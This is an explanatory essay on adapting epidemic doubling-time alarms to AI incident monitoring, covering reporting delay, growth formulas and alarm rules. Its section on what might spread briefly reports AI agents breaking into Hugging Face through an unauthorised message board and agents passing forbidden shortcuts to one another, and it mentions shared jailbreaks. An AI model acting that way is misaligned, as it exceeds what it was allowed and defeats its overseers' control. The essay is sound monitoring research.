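# Doubling time as an early warning of spreading AI incidents, and the validation it would need

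## The proposal: watching AI incidents as epidemics are watched

Health officials track disease so that they can act on what they find. Hall, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the current definition of public health surveillance as "the ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, and interpretation of health data". One of its purposes is early warning. When cases of a disease start to climb, epidemiologists often express the speed as a doubling time, which is how long the count would take to double if it kept growing at its current rate. A short doubling time can be a reason to worry while the count is still small. Officials can choose a threshold in advance and raise an alarm when growth crosses it.

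The public also learns of harm from AI systems through a stream of reports, and some of that harm seems to spread. For example, users may share a trick for getting around a chatbot's safeguards, or a group that has automated one break-in may repeat it. The proposal is to compute a doubling time from reports of such incidents, set a threshold, and treat a doubling time below it as an early warning that something is spreading.

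### How disease surveillance counts

An invented outbreak can illustrate the terms of epidemiology. People in a town of 40,000 begin to fall ill with a stomach infection. Before the health office can count them, it needs a case definition. This is a set of standard criteria for classifying whether a person has a given condition, as defined in *Lesson 1* of CDC's introductory epidemiology course. The office defines a case as any resident with diarrhoea that began on or after 1 March and lasted more than a day. It then groups patients by the week they fell ill.

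| Week of illness | New cases known at the end of week 5 | New cases known two months later | Running total, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| 5 | 8 | 21 | 54 |
| 6 | – | 12 | 66 |

Incidence is the number of new cases in a period. The cumulative count is the running total of cases, so it can never fall. In week 6 the outbreak is shrinking, but the total still rises from 54 to 66. Dividing new cases by the population gives a rate. The 21 new cases in week 5 are about 5 per 10,000 residents, but in a city of four million, the same number might go unnoticed.

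The outbreak in the invented town is growing by about half every week, but at the end of week 5 the office has recorded weekly counts of 4, 6, 9, 11 and 8 cases, which suggest that the worst is over. The missing patients are already ill but have not yet seen a doctor, or their samples are waiting in a laboratory. This lag between an event and its appearance in the data is called the reporting delay. *Nowcast-It*, a paper on software for correcting reporting delays, gives a range from several days for influenza and Ebola to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* gives a milder example than the town's, in which one week's dengue count is 90 a week later, 95 after five weeks and 100 after ten. Epidemiologists use the term nowcasting for estimating the final count before the late reports arrive.

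Changing the case definition can also change the count. If the office had decided in week 4 to include anyone who had vomited, its count would have jumped even with no additional infections. Definitions change during real outbreaks. CDC published its first SARS definition on 21 March 2003 and had revised it several times by June. How broad a definition should be depends on its purpose. Officials watching for plague or anthrax want a broad one that catches nearly every true case, even if it includes some other illnesses, while an investigator looking for the source of a salmonella outbreak wants only confirmed infections.

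*Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), an operational guide from the World Health Organization (WHO), sets out what should happen after disease data cross an alert threshold. The threshold is a number of cases, a rate or a trend that officials set in advance. Data that reach it produce a signal, which someone must then verify because it may be a hoax or an artefact of the data. A verified signal becomes an event, and an event becomes an alert only if a risk assessment shows that it calls for a response. An alarm set off by a short doubling time is a signal in this sense, so it does not by itself establish that an outbreak is under way.

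WHO also separates two streams of information. Indicator-based surveillance collects structured counts that clinics and other fixed sources report under standard case definitions. Event-based surveillance collects other available information, which is mostly unstructured and irregular. Public records of AI incidents come largely from the news, so they look much more like the event-based stream.

### What an AI incident is

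An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. This definition follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the harms as injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, but has not, is an AI hazard.

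*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) draws the line elsewhere, admitting near harm as well as harm. An episode can count if a fraudster clones a voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer at the last moment. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not count, because its built-in safeguard worked. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act ties a "serious incident" mainly to harm that has happened, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some deceptive behaviour by a model that raises the risk of catastrophe before anyone is hurt. The paper also lists as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which matters a good deal to anyone measuring growth.

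Most of the incidents researchers count come from two public records. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive to which anyone can submit a published report. Its editors attach each report to an existing incident or open a new one, so ten articles about one crash should make one incident. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in it on 13 October 2025. By September 2026 its incident identifiers had reached 1697, but that number is not a total. The second record, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), is largely automated. A commercial news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events among them into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. In late November 2026 AIM held about 19,273 entries. They include incidents, such as someone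 making pornographic images of female students at a school in Bologna, and hazards, such as the Royal Air Force's plan to fly AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft from 2027. The AIID and AIM totals are not comparable, and neither necessarily tracks real harm.

### What might spread

The proposal has three rather different kinds of event in view.

One is the shared jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who finds one can post it, and anyone who reads the post can try it on a chatbot. Professional attackers are not the only people who do this. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) is a survey of ordinary users in which 168 men and 60 women had jailbroken a chatbot, many of them to explore its boundaries, to amuse themselves or to get information it had refused them. Jailbreaking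 for these reasons need not hurt anybody. Anyone tracking jailbreaks must therefore decide whether to count attempts, successes or the harm that follows, and only harm (or, for AIID, near harm) makes an incident.

A campaign by a single group can also produce a rising count. One OECD entry from November 2026 concerns hackers linked to China who, according to Amazon's threat intelligence team, used an autonomous tool called Cairn to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in university and medical imaging servers in East Asia. Each new victim of such a campaign adds to the count, but the victims need not infect one another, and the attackers decide whether to continue. The count also depends on how the campaign is recorded, since Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the whole campaign alongside separate records for episodes within it, where both are useful.

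Behaviour can also pass between AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe this as an epidemic in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. An agent that would rarely invent a forbidden shortcut may still follow one when another agent's messages present it as established work, and may then pass it on. Their motivating case is the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, reported roughly 1,200 participants on an unauthorised message board and about 700 agents taking part in the attack. Wu and colleagues do not settle how the agents first converged on the board.

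### Who has borrowed from epidemiology, and for what

The closest existing proposal is by Abraham and colleagues. They reason that health agencies have long had to act on data with late reports, patchy detection and surges of media attention, and that AI incident data have the same faults. They correct the counts for reporting delay, adjust for media attention and divide by exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as miles driven for self-driving cars. They then place each type of incident in one of six phases, beginning with "no evidenced occurrence" and "rare occurrence" and ending, if all goes well, with "rare and mitigated". Each phase has its own set of policy measures. The third phase, rapid expansion, begins when the incident rate rises faster than deployment. A growth alarm would presumably aim to detect when a type of incident enters that phase.

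Abraham and colleagues built the statistical pipeline, but they judged it and similar models inadequate on their own for determining risk. They assign the decision to people who know the technology "rather than algorithmic count-based triggers". A doubling-time threshold that raises an alarm without a panel's judgement is a trigger of that type.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish a rise in harm per use from a rise in AI use. It compares AI systems with pathogens because both meet populations of unknown size, exposure to both is hard to measure, and reporting is uneven. The method starts with a precisely worded question, which functions much like a case definition, and then compares one period with another. In the paper's case study of chatbots and self-harm, the periods are the calendar years 2024 and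 2025. The result is a label such as "escalating" or "receding", or a statement that the data cannot support one. This is useful for deciding where regulators should look, but comparing whole years is slow for early warning.

Other researchers use the mathematics of contagion without addressing surveillance. *Contagion Networks* (2026), for example, adapts models that divide a population into susceptible, infected and sometimes recovered members. It treats a preference held by an AI system that evaluates other systems' work as the "infection", and examines when such a preference will cascade through a chain of agents.

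The phrase "AI epidemiology" refers to a different proposal. In December 2025, Tempest-Walters (2025), in *AI Epidemiology*, proposed that institutions track how their own experts respond to AI advice. If oncologists keep overriding a certain kind of treatment suggestion, for example, the system records each override along with scores for the suggestion's risk, accuracy and fit with institutional guidelines, and it warns the next doctor who receives similar advice. The scores play the part that cholesterol and blood pressure play in predicting heart attacks. Tempest-Walters contrasts this framework, which estimates how far to trust one particular output, with disease surveillance, which tracks whether influenza rose 40 percent in a region this week. The framework could therefore work perfectly without warning that a jailbreak was spreading.

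### The argument in five premises

Nobody has yet published a test of a doubling-time alarm on AI incident data, so the case for one has to rest on an argument from disease surveillance. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Doubling time computed from reports measures the growth of events.
2. A threshold on doubling time separates spread from noise early enough to act.
3. Such alarms have held up on data they were not built on.
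4. AI incident reports track AI incidents.
5. AI incidents spread in a way that makes past growth informative about future growth.

Therefore, when the doubling time of AI incident reports falls below a well-chosen threshold, that is an early warning of more incidents to come.

Premise 1 is about measurement, and the invented town shows why measurement matters. Between weeks 4 and 5, the number of reports on hand fell from 11 to 8 while the actual number of illnesses rose from 14 to 21.

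Premise 2 requires the alarm to be both reliable and early, and these requirements conflict. A rise from two incidents to four is a doubling, but it may be chance. Waiting for larger numbers settles whether it is, but shortens the lead time, the interval between the alarm and the event it is meant to precede.

Premise 3 concerns the warning rule's track record. An analyst who picks a threshold after seeing how an outbreak went can nearly always find one that would have given a warning in time, so the rule has to be judged on other outbreaks or on later data from the same one. For now, that track record has to come from disease outbreaks.

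Premise 4 requires that the share of incidents reporters and editors catch, which epidemiologists call ascertainment, either stays steady enough or changes in a way that analysts can correct for. The records don't have to be complete. If reporters and editors consistently catch one incident in twenty, reports double when incidents double.

Premise 5 assumes that AI incidents are contagious, meaning that one incident makes further incidents more likely. Epidemics keep growing in this way, because this week's patients infect next week's. Many incidents can instead share a common cause, such as a faulty update that reaches every customer of a product on the same day. The count then rises sharply, but the incidents may stop once the supplier withdraws the update, however short the doubling time was the day before.

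The argument needs all five. If reports did not track incidents, even a well-designed alarm would go off whenever newspapers took a new interest in AI. If earlier incidents did not lead to later ones, the alarm could measure last month's growth correctly without helping to predict next month's. The alarm's usefulness may also depend on the kind of event. It might work for a jailbreak that users copy from one another but be useless against a single group that can stop or restart whenever it likes.

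## Doubling time and what it measures

Premise 1 is that a doubling time computed from reports measures the growth of events. An analyst can compute a doubling time from almost any series of counts, including many unrelated to spread. The meaning of the result depends on the series used, how many events it contains and whether growth is close to exponential.

### From growth rate to doubling time

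Growth is exponential when a count rises by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If y₀ is the starting count and r the growth rate, the count after time t is

y(t) = y₀ e^(rt)

After one doubling time T, the count is 2y₀, so e^(rT) = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives rT = ln 2, and therefore

T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

Two counts are enough for an estimate. If the count goes from y₁ to y₂ over an interval Δt, then r = (ln y₂ − ln y₁) / Δt, and

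T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(y₂ / y₁)

In the invented town, 14 people fell ill in week 4 and 21 in week 5. The growth rate is ln(21/14), or 0.405 a week, and the doubling time is 1.7 weeks, or 12 days. At the end of week 5, the incomplete counts were 11 for week 4 and 8 for week 5, which give a growth rate of −0.318 a week. A negative growth rate means a halving time, here 15 days.

The rate r is logarithmic, so it differs from the percentage by which a count grows each day. According to *The growth rate of COVID-19* in the maths magazine Plus, an r of 0.01 a day is daily growth of about 1 percent, but an r of 0.35 is daily growth of 42 percent. Dividing 0.693 by 0.42 instead of 0.35 would give a doubling time of 1.7 days rather than the correct 2.0.

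Logarithms also show exactly when premise 1 is true. If reporters and editors catch a share a of all events, then reports = a × events and ln(reports) = ln(a) + ln(events), so the growth rate of reports is the growth rate of events plus the growth rate of a. Premise 1 therefore holds when a is constant. But if a rises by 5 percent a week while events stay level, reports will double about every 14 weeks. Events are in turn exposure (the amount of use) multiplied by events per unit of use, so a doubling time from raw counts combines growth in use with growth in risk. Abraham and colleagues divide by exposure to try to separate the two.

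### Fitting a line through the counts

An error in either count can distort an estimate based on only two, so analysts usually fit a line to more counts. They plot the natural logarithm of each count against time, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line, ln y = rt + b, whose slope r is the growth rate. For the final counts in weeks 1 to 5 of the town's outbreak, the slope is 0.416 a week, which gives a doubling time of 11.7 days.

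Kamvar, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Epidemic curves made easy using the R package incidence*, fitted lines to the logarithms of daily Zika counts from two places in Colombia. While the outbreak was growing, r was 0.067 a day, a doubling time of 10.4 days (95 percent interval 9.3 to 11.8). Afterwards, cases halved about every 14 days. Their software chose 15 November 2015 as the turning point because splitting the data there gave the best-fitting pair of lines. This required later data, so nobody could have done it in early November. Regression on logarithms also can't use days with no cases, since zero has no logarithm, so an analyst must drop those days or merge them into longer periods.

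Analysts may get different doubling times from the same case reports, depending on how many days they include and how they smooth the counts. *A simplified estimate of the Effective Reproduction Number R_t* (Bonifazi, Lista and colleagues, 2020) used the last 14 days of Italian COVID-19 cases, partly because laboratories tested fewer people at weekends, which made daily counts fluctuate. A long window smooths out these fluctuations, but it also keeps old growth in the estimate after the trend has changed. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) smooths the cases first, then calculates r as the difference between the logarithms of successive values of the modelled curve, so r depends on the model as well as on the cases. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly,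 2022) argues that choices about smoothing can amount to assumptions about how the disease spreads.

### Doubling time and the reproduction number

During the COVID-19 pandemic, politicians and the media mostly followed a different measure, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. But R counts infections per generation, not per unit of time. An R of 2 means that each generation of infections is twice as large as the last, whether a generation takes two days or twenty. *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* calls the growth rate r an epidemic's speed and R its strength.

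Converting one into the other requires the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the moment they infect someone else. If that interval is always g days, cases multiply by R every g days and by 2 every T days, so

R = 2^(g/T)

Bonifazi and colleagues mention two values of g for COVID-19. Germany's public health institute assumed four days, and an average estimated from Italian patients was 6.7 days. If cases double every seven days, R is about 1.5 with the first value and about 1.9 with the second. Intervals also vary between pairs of patients, and allowing for the variation in the Italian data lowers the second figure to about 1.8.

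Bonifazi and colleagues prefer doubling time or r as an indicator because neither requires a guess at g. A simulation by Parag and colleagues partly supports this preference. When they assumed a generation interval a third too short for an Ebola-like epidemic, their estimates of R changed while those of r stayed mostly stable. However, they do not conclude that r is always better. If the interval is well known, R yields r and also indicates how much transmission officials must prevent, which is more than half at an R of 2.

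For a shared jailbreak, the generation interval would be the time between a user learning the trick and passing it on. Computing a doubling time does not require knowing this interval, so anyone with a list of dated incidents can do it. But the formula also produces a doubling time for incidents that do not cause one another, such as those from a faulty update, for which R is zero.

### Running totals

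A doubling time computed from the running total is right during sustained exponential growth, when new cases and their total grow at the same rate, but it can be badly misleading when growth isn't exponential. The running total is still tempting to use because its curve is smooth. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, applied the two-point formula to running totals of confirmed Ebola cases.

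Take an outbreak with exactly 50 new cases every day.

| Running total | New cases per day | Days until the total doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 40 |

To go from 500 to 1,000, the outbreak needs another 500 cases, which takes 10 days. The next doubling needs 1,000 cases and the one after that 2,000. Someone who watched only the total would think that the outbreak was slowing down, although incidence is flat throughout. (The formula T = ln 2 / r, applied to the total's growth of 50 in 500, gives 6.9 days instead of 10, because it assumes that daily cases will rise along with the total. That figure also doubles from each row to the next.)

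A recently started running total, by contrast, can overstate growth. A register that opens today and receives 50 cases a day will hold 50 tonight and 100 tomorrow night, which is a doubling time of one day. A new database of AI incidents, or a new category in an old one, would show the same rapid doubling at first even if incidents were not increasing. Totals can also hide a decline. In week 6 of the town's outbreak, new cases had a halving time of about nine days, while the total had a doubling time of 24 days.

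Running totals also make estimates look more precise than they are. Each total contains all the earlier counts, so a mistake in week 3 reappears in every later week, but the usual fitting methods assume that errors are independent. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 epidemics at each of three noise levels and estimated R for each epidemic from both weekly cases and running totals. On average, both sets of estimates were fairly accurate, but the 99 percent intervals from running totals contained the true value only about 25 percent of the time. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found a similar pattern in published work, where the typical interval for R was about 85 percent narrower in models that used cumulative counts than in those that used weekly or similar counts.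 King and colleagues advise modellers never to fit cumulative data. An alarm for AI incidents should therefore use new incidents per period.

### Growth slower than exponential

Many epidemics slow down well before they peak, as people become more careful or fewer of them remain susceptible. Smirnova, DeCamp and Chowell (2021), in *Mathematical and Statistical Analysis of Doubling Times*, describe such growth with one extra parameter. If C is the running total, new cases per day are

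C′ = k C^p

where k is a constant and p lies between 0 and 1. When p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes ln 2 / k. When p is 0, the same number of people fall ill every day, as in the table above. For values of p below 1, the time from C to 2C is

(2^(1−p) − 1) × C^(1−p) / ((1 − p) k)

C is twice as large at the start of each doubling as at the start of the previous one, so each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. When p is 0, that factor is 2, which gives the sequence of 10, 20 and 40 days. When p is 0.5, the factor is 1.41, so if an outbreak first doubles in 5 days, its fifth doubling takes 20 days. When p is 0.9, the factor is only 1.07, which would be hard to tell from exponential growth in a short series.

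Smirnova and her co-authors suggest watching the sequence of doubling times as well as the latest one. They say the most dangerous epidemics double many times at nearly constant intervals, while milder threats double a few times at rapidly lengthening intervals. They simulated 500 noisy outbreaks of 35 days and found that the first few doublings were enough to estimate how fast the intervals were lengthening. This was a rather easy test, because they generated the outbreaks with the same model they were fitting. They also found that the model described early COVID-19 well in eight countries, with average doubling times from 1.9 days in Italy to 4.1 days in Canada.

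In *The doubling time analysis for modified infectious disease Richards model*, Smirnova, Pidgeon and colleagues (2022) extend the model to S-shaped curves, in which the total levels off at a final size. Once the total reaches half that size, it can never double again, so the time to the next doubling goes to infinity. On the simplest S-shaped curve, the total reaches this halfway point exactly when daily cases peak.

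A doubling time is therefore a fair summary of recent growth but a poor forecast if growth is already slowing. Anyone who extends it several doublings ahead assumes that growth will stay exponential (p = 1) and that no ceiling is near.

### Small counts

Suppose a database records 4 incidents of some type in one week and 8 in the next. The two-point formula gives a doubling time of exactly seven days. To see how much chance could have contributed, treat the incidents as independent events that occur at some underlying rate. Weekly counts then follow a Poisson distribution, and the variance of the logarithm of a count is roughly 1 divided by the count. The calculation has four steps:

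1. The estimated growth rate is ln(8/4) = 0.693 a week.
2. Its standard error is √(1/4 + 1/8) = 0.612.
3. The 95 percent interval is 0.693 ± 1.96 × 0.612, or from −0.507 to 1.893 a week.
4. Dividing 7 × ln 2 = 4.85 days by each end gives halving in 9.6 days at the lower end and doubling in 2.6 days at the upper.

These two counts are thus compatible with very fast growth, no growth or a fairly quick decline. With counts of 40 and 80, the estimated doubling time is still seven days, but the standard error of the growth rate falls to √(1/40 + 1/80) = 0.194. The interval for the growth rate runs from 0.314 to 1.073 a week, which gives a doubling time between 4.5 and 15.5 days. Under the same approximation, the first count must be at least about 12 for a doubling to exclude zero growth.

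Poisson intervals are probably too narrow for AI incidents. They assume that incidents occur independently, but one campaign may produce six entries in a week, and one journalist's investigation may reveal several old cases at once. Such clustering makes counts more variable than the formula allows.

### Near zero growth

The interval for the counts of 4 and 8 is also awkward because it passes through infinity. It runs from doubling in 2.6 days to halving in 9.6, so it contains the doubling times longer than 2.6 days, infinity, and the halving times longer than 9.6. A doubling time of one day and a halving time of five are both outside it. This happens because r is the denominator of the formula and can be zero.

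| Growth rate r per day | Change per day | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +10.5% | doubles in 6.9 days |
| 0.01 | +1.0% | doubles in 69 days |
| 0.001 | +0.1% | doubles in 693 days |
| 0 | 0% | infinite |
| −0.001 | −0.1% | halves in 693 days |
| −0.01 | −1.0% | halves in 69 days |

From the third row to the fifth, the daily change falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the result goes from doubling in almost two years, through an infinite doubling time, to halving in almost two years. A graph of doubling times will therefore jump sharply whenever an outbreak is roughly stable.

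Italy's National Agency for Regional Health Services had to handle these jumps when it built a public early-warning display around doubling time. Carinci, Veltro and colleagues (2022), in *A novel plot for the early alert of epidemic growth*, describe this "doubling plot", which the agency published for every region from February 2021. The formula is

Td = log(2) / log(1 + r/100)

where r, unlike elsewhere in this section, is the daily percentage change. Growth of 5 percent a day gives a doubling time of 14.2 days. A fall of 5 percent gives −13.5, which is a halving time of 13.5 days. If nothing changes, the denominator is zero and Td has no value.

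The display has two main graphs. One plots Td against the quantity officials are watching and traces that point over time, so a region with few patients but fast growth appears in a different place from one with full hospitals and slow growth. The other shows Td alone as a line over time. The designers inverted the doubling-time axis so that shorter, more alarming times appear higher, and they set cutoffs for extreme values. A further row shows the watched quantity itself. From July 2021 the agency used the plot for the three measures that determined COVID-19 restrictions: weekly incidence and the shares of intensive-care and ordinary ward beds in use. Bed use depends on discharges as well as admissions, so its doubling time measures pressure on hospitals more directly than it measures infection.

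Carinci and colleagues report that the plot highlighted early alerts, particularly when growth was beginning. But their abstract gives neither its sensitivity (the share of true outbreaks it caught) nor its false-alarm rate. The plot is a good example of a doubling-time warning in official use, but the abstract does not establish that its warnings were reliable.

British officials handled the same problem with a label. In December 2021, the UK Health Security Agency's *Epidemiology Modelling Review Group* (2021) estimated that infections in England were changing by between −1 and +2 percent a day. It gave the doubling time as "Flat", its term for any doubling or halving time over 40 days. England still had between 54,000 and 86,000 new infections a day. The panel also warned that R, as an average, would not be expected to reflect a new variant while its numbers were low. A doubling time calculated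 from combined counts has the same weakness. If a database receives 100 routine incidents every week and a new type goes from 5 to 10, the new type has doubled in a week, but the combined count has a doubling time of 15 weeks.

For these reasons many analysts prefer to plot the growth rate, r, which passes smoothly through zero and shows growth and decline on one scale. Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, argue that r is often the better guide to how quickly an epidemic is growing or declining, though they concede that the public finds a doubling time easier to grasp during growth. A doubling time of 14 days is equivalent to a growth rate of about 0.05 a day, so an agency can set its alarm threshold on r and announce the result as a doubling time.

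## Threshold crossing and the alarm rule

Premise 2 is that a threshold on doubling time separates spread from noise early enough to act. Testing it requires an alarm rule, which is a condition on the data that triggers a warning. The condition must be precise enough that any two people with the same data would agree on whether it holds, such as "the doubling time of weekly reports is below 14 days for two weeks in a row." Epidemiologists also use many rules that ignore growth, so a growth rule is worth adopting only if it does better than those.

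### Four kinds of alarm rule

The simplest threshold is a fixed level. *The early warning and response systems in Syria* (Alhaffar, Abbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in northern Syria that raised a measles alert when a district had more than five cases per 100,000 people in a week. A fixed level is easy to explain and needs no historical data, but it doesn't account for what is normal in a given place.

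A rule based on deviation from a baseline sets the alarm threshold using counts from ordinary weeks. The threshold might be, for example, the mean of those counts plus two standard deviations (a measure of how much they usually vary). If the counts follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of ordinary weeks will exceed that threshold by chance. Cildoz, Gaston and colleagues (2024), in *Early detection of new pandemic waves*, used three standard deviations around a recent stable period in the Spanish region of Navarre. Their chart signalled a new COVID-19 wave on 17 October 2021, while the usual index did not cross its fixed level of 100 cases per 100,000 until 5 November. Their signal came earlier partly because their index gave more weight to recent days.

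Baselines can also go out of date. Uganda used a malaria threshold at the 75th percentile, the level that a quarter of past counts exceed. *Evaluation of malaria outbreak detection methods, Uganda, 2022* (Zalwango, Zalwango and colleagues, 2024) reports that this threshold put more than half of districts in epidemic mode in 2022. Officials then had to limit the national response to the districts with the highest rates of complicated malaria.

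A growth rule compares recent counts with each other. For bloody diarrhoea, jaundice and severe respiratory infections, the Syrian network's threshold was twice the average of the previous three weeks. A steadily growing count crosses that threshold if it doubles in about 13 days or less, so the rule is in effect a threshold on doubling time.

The fourth kind of rule uses volatility. *The epidemic volatility index, a novel early warning tool* (Kostoulas, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) borrows the idea from stock markets. Its index, EVI, is the relative change from one day to the next in the standard deviation of daily cases over a recent window. The rule warns only when EVI exceeds a threshold and the latest count is above the previous week's average. During steady exponential growth, EVI equals the daily growth rate of cases. If cases grow by 10 percent a day, every count in today's window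 is 10 percent larger than the matching count in yesterday's, so the standard deviation also rises by 10 percent. EVI and the growth rate differ when growth is uneven or just beginning.

To compare the four kinds, suppose the invented town had 3, 5, 4, 6, 2, 4, 5 and 3 cases in the eight weeks before its outbreak, then 4, 6, 9, 14 and 21 in the next five weeks.

| Kind of rule | Condition for an alarm | Alarms in the eight quiet weeks | First alarm in the outbreak |
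|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | At least 20 cases in a week | 0 | Week 5 |
| Baseline | More than the quiet weeks' mean plus two standard deviations (6.6 cases) | 0 | Week 3 |
| Growth | Doubling time from one week to the next under 14 days | 3 | Week 2 |
| Volatility | Standard deviation of the last four counts rises by more than half, and cases rise | 0 | Week 2 |

The thresholds are arbitrary, so the table doesn't show which rule is better. All three of the growth rule's false alarms came from rises of only two cases. If the office waits for two consecutive weeks of fast growth, it avoids these false alarms, but the true alarm moves to week 3, when the baseline rule would have gone off anyway.

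### The Paris emergency-call alarm

Gaubert, Akian and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and monitoring the evolution of the Covid-19 epidemic*, built a growth alarm for the emergency medical services of Paris and its inner suburbs, which serve 6.77 million people. They used two daily series. One was the number of COVID-19 calls that ended in medical advice, which tend to come early in an illness. The other was the number of ambulances and mobile intensive care units sent out, which rises later but is much less noisy. The rule works as follows:

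1. Take the number of advice calls on each of the last ten days.
2. Estimate the growth rate from the slope of a line through their logarithms.
3. Use the scatter of the points around the line to calculate the probability that the true slope is positive.
4. Issue a warning if that probability is at least 25 percent, and an alarm if it is at least 75 percent.
5. Repeat the calculation for vehicles. If the probability is at least 75 percent there too, the alarm becomes a confirmed alarm.

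The table below applies steps 3 and 4 to four invented slopes, each with a standard error of 0.02 a day.

| Fitted slope per day | Doubling or halving time | Probability of growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | doubles in 23 days | 91% | alarm |
| 0.01 | doubles in 69 days | 68% | warning |
| −0.01 | halves in 69 days | 32% | warning |
| −0.03 | halves in 23 days | 9% | nothing |

The rule can issue a warning even when the best estimate is that calls are falling. Gaubert and colleagues accepted this because they considered an unjustified warning bothersome but generally harmless. If calls are exactly flat and the statistical model is right, the calculated probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. The rule would give at least a warning on three days in four and an alarm on one day in four. It may perform worse on real calls, since the model assumes that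 each day's error is independent of the last.

This alarm tests only the direction of growth. Gaubert and colleagues suggest a second alarm for speed, which goes off when there is at least a 50% chance that the doubling time is below a limit, such as 14 days. None of the slopes in the table would trigger it. They also give a stricter version, in which growth must exceed the threshold even at the low end of its confidence interval, and a more sensitive one that uses the high end.

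The choice between these versions matters a lot when counts are small. In the earlier example, incidents rose from 4 to 8 in a week. With a 14-day threshold and 95 percent confidence, the even-odds and sensitive versions raise an alarm and the strict one does not. With a rise from 40 to 80, all three do. The sensitive version would raise an alarm even if the count stayed at 4, because counts this small are consistent with fast growth.

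In central Paris, the basic rule would have given a warning by 24 February 2020, an alarm on 25 February and a confirmed alarm on 27 February, nearly three weeks before France's lockdown. These dates are a reconstruction, because Gaubert and colleagues developed the rule after 20 March. They did not measure its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Both series also jumped between 23 and 25 February, more abruptly than epidemic models can easily explain. Parisians were then returning from holidays in northern Italy, where the first lockdowns had begun, so the jump may reflect imported infections, worried callers or both.

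The advice calls were later misleading in the opposite direction. They peaked on 13 March, but would have peaked around 20 March if they had tracked people's first symptoms, and vehicle dispatches kept rising until 27 March. Gaubert and colleagues attribute the early peak to official instructions to phone the emergency number and to a presidential address on 12 March. An alarm on AI incidents would be prone to similar errors because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, raw counts also depend on how likely people are to report.

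CDC now routinely uses the same kind of rule in the United States. Under the method in its *Behind the Model*, infections in an area are "growing" if the probability that the reproduction number R exceeds 1 is above 90 percent, and "likely growing" if it is between 75 and 90 percent. This rule also tests direction, and the agency notes in *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* that the categories do not reflect how much disease there is.

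### Growth rules and noisy data

Malaria provides a direct comparison between a growth rule and its rivals. Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection*, used about ten years of weekly counts from health facilities in ten Ethiopian districts, a total of 687,903 cases confirmed under the microscope. They tested four classes of rule:

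- a percentile of the counts for the same week in other years
- the mean for that week plus some number of standard deviations
- the share of blood slides that tested positive
- the slope of log weekly cases, meaning the logarithm of this week's count minus that of last week's

For the slope, they tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.7 a week, which correspond to doubling times of about three and a half weeks down to one. Every rule required two weeks in a row above its threshold, and after an alert they ignored any further alerts for six months.

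Because there was no agreed definition of a malaria epidemic, Teklehaimanot and colleagues scored each alert by the number of cases it might have helped to prevent. They allowed two weeks to organise a response, then counted the cases above the seasonal average over the next 8 or 24 weeks. For comparison, they also scored alerts on random weeks and alerts timed with perfect hindsight.

The percentile rule did best overall. With an 8-week window and a threshold at the 85th percentile, it gave 0.72 alerts a year, which covered about 32 percent of the preventable cases. The log-slope rule did only slightly better than random alerts and much worse than the other rules. The largest proportional jumps tended to come when cases were very few, perhaps by chance, so the rule often went off at unhelpful times.

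The comparison favored the percentile and mean rules, which used data from later years that no health office could have had at the time. But the slide-positivity rule, like the log slope, used no data from other years, and it still beat the log slope. The result is therefore strong evidence against a rule that compares one week with the next in small, noisy data, but weaker evidence against the Paris method, which fits a line to ten days of numerous calls and accounts for their scatter. A growth rule is attractive for a new type of AI incident because there are no past years from which to build a baseline, but such incidents also begin with the small counts on which the log slope did badly.

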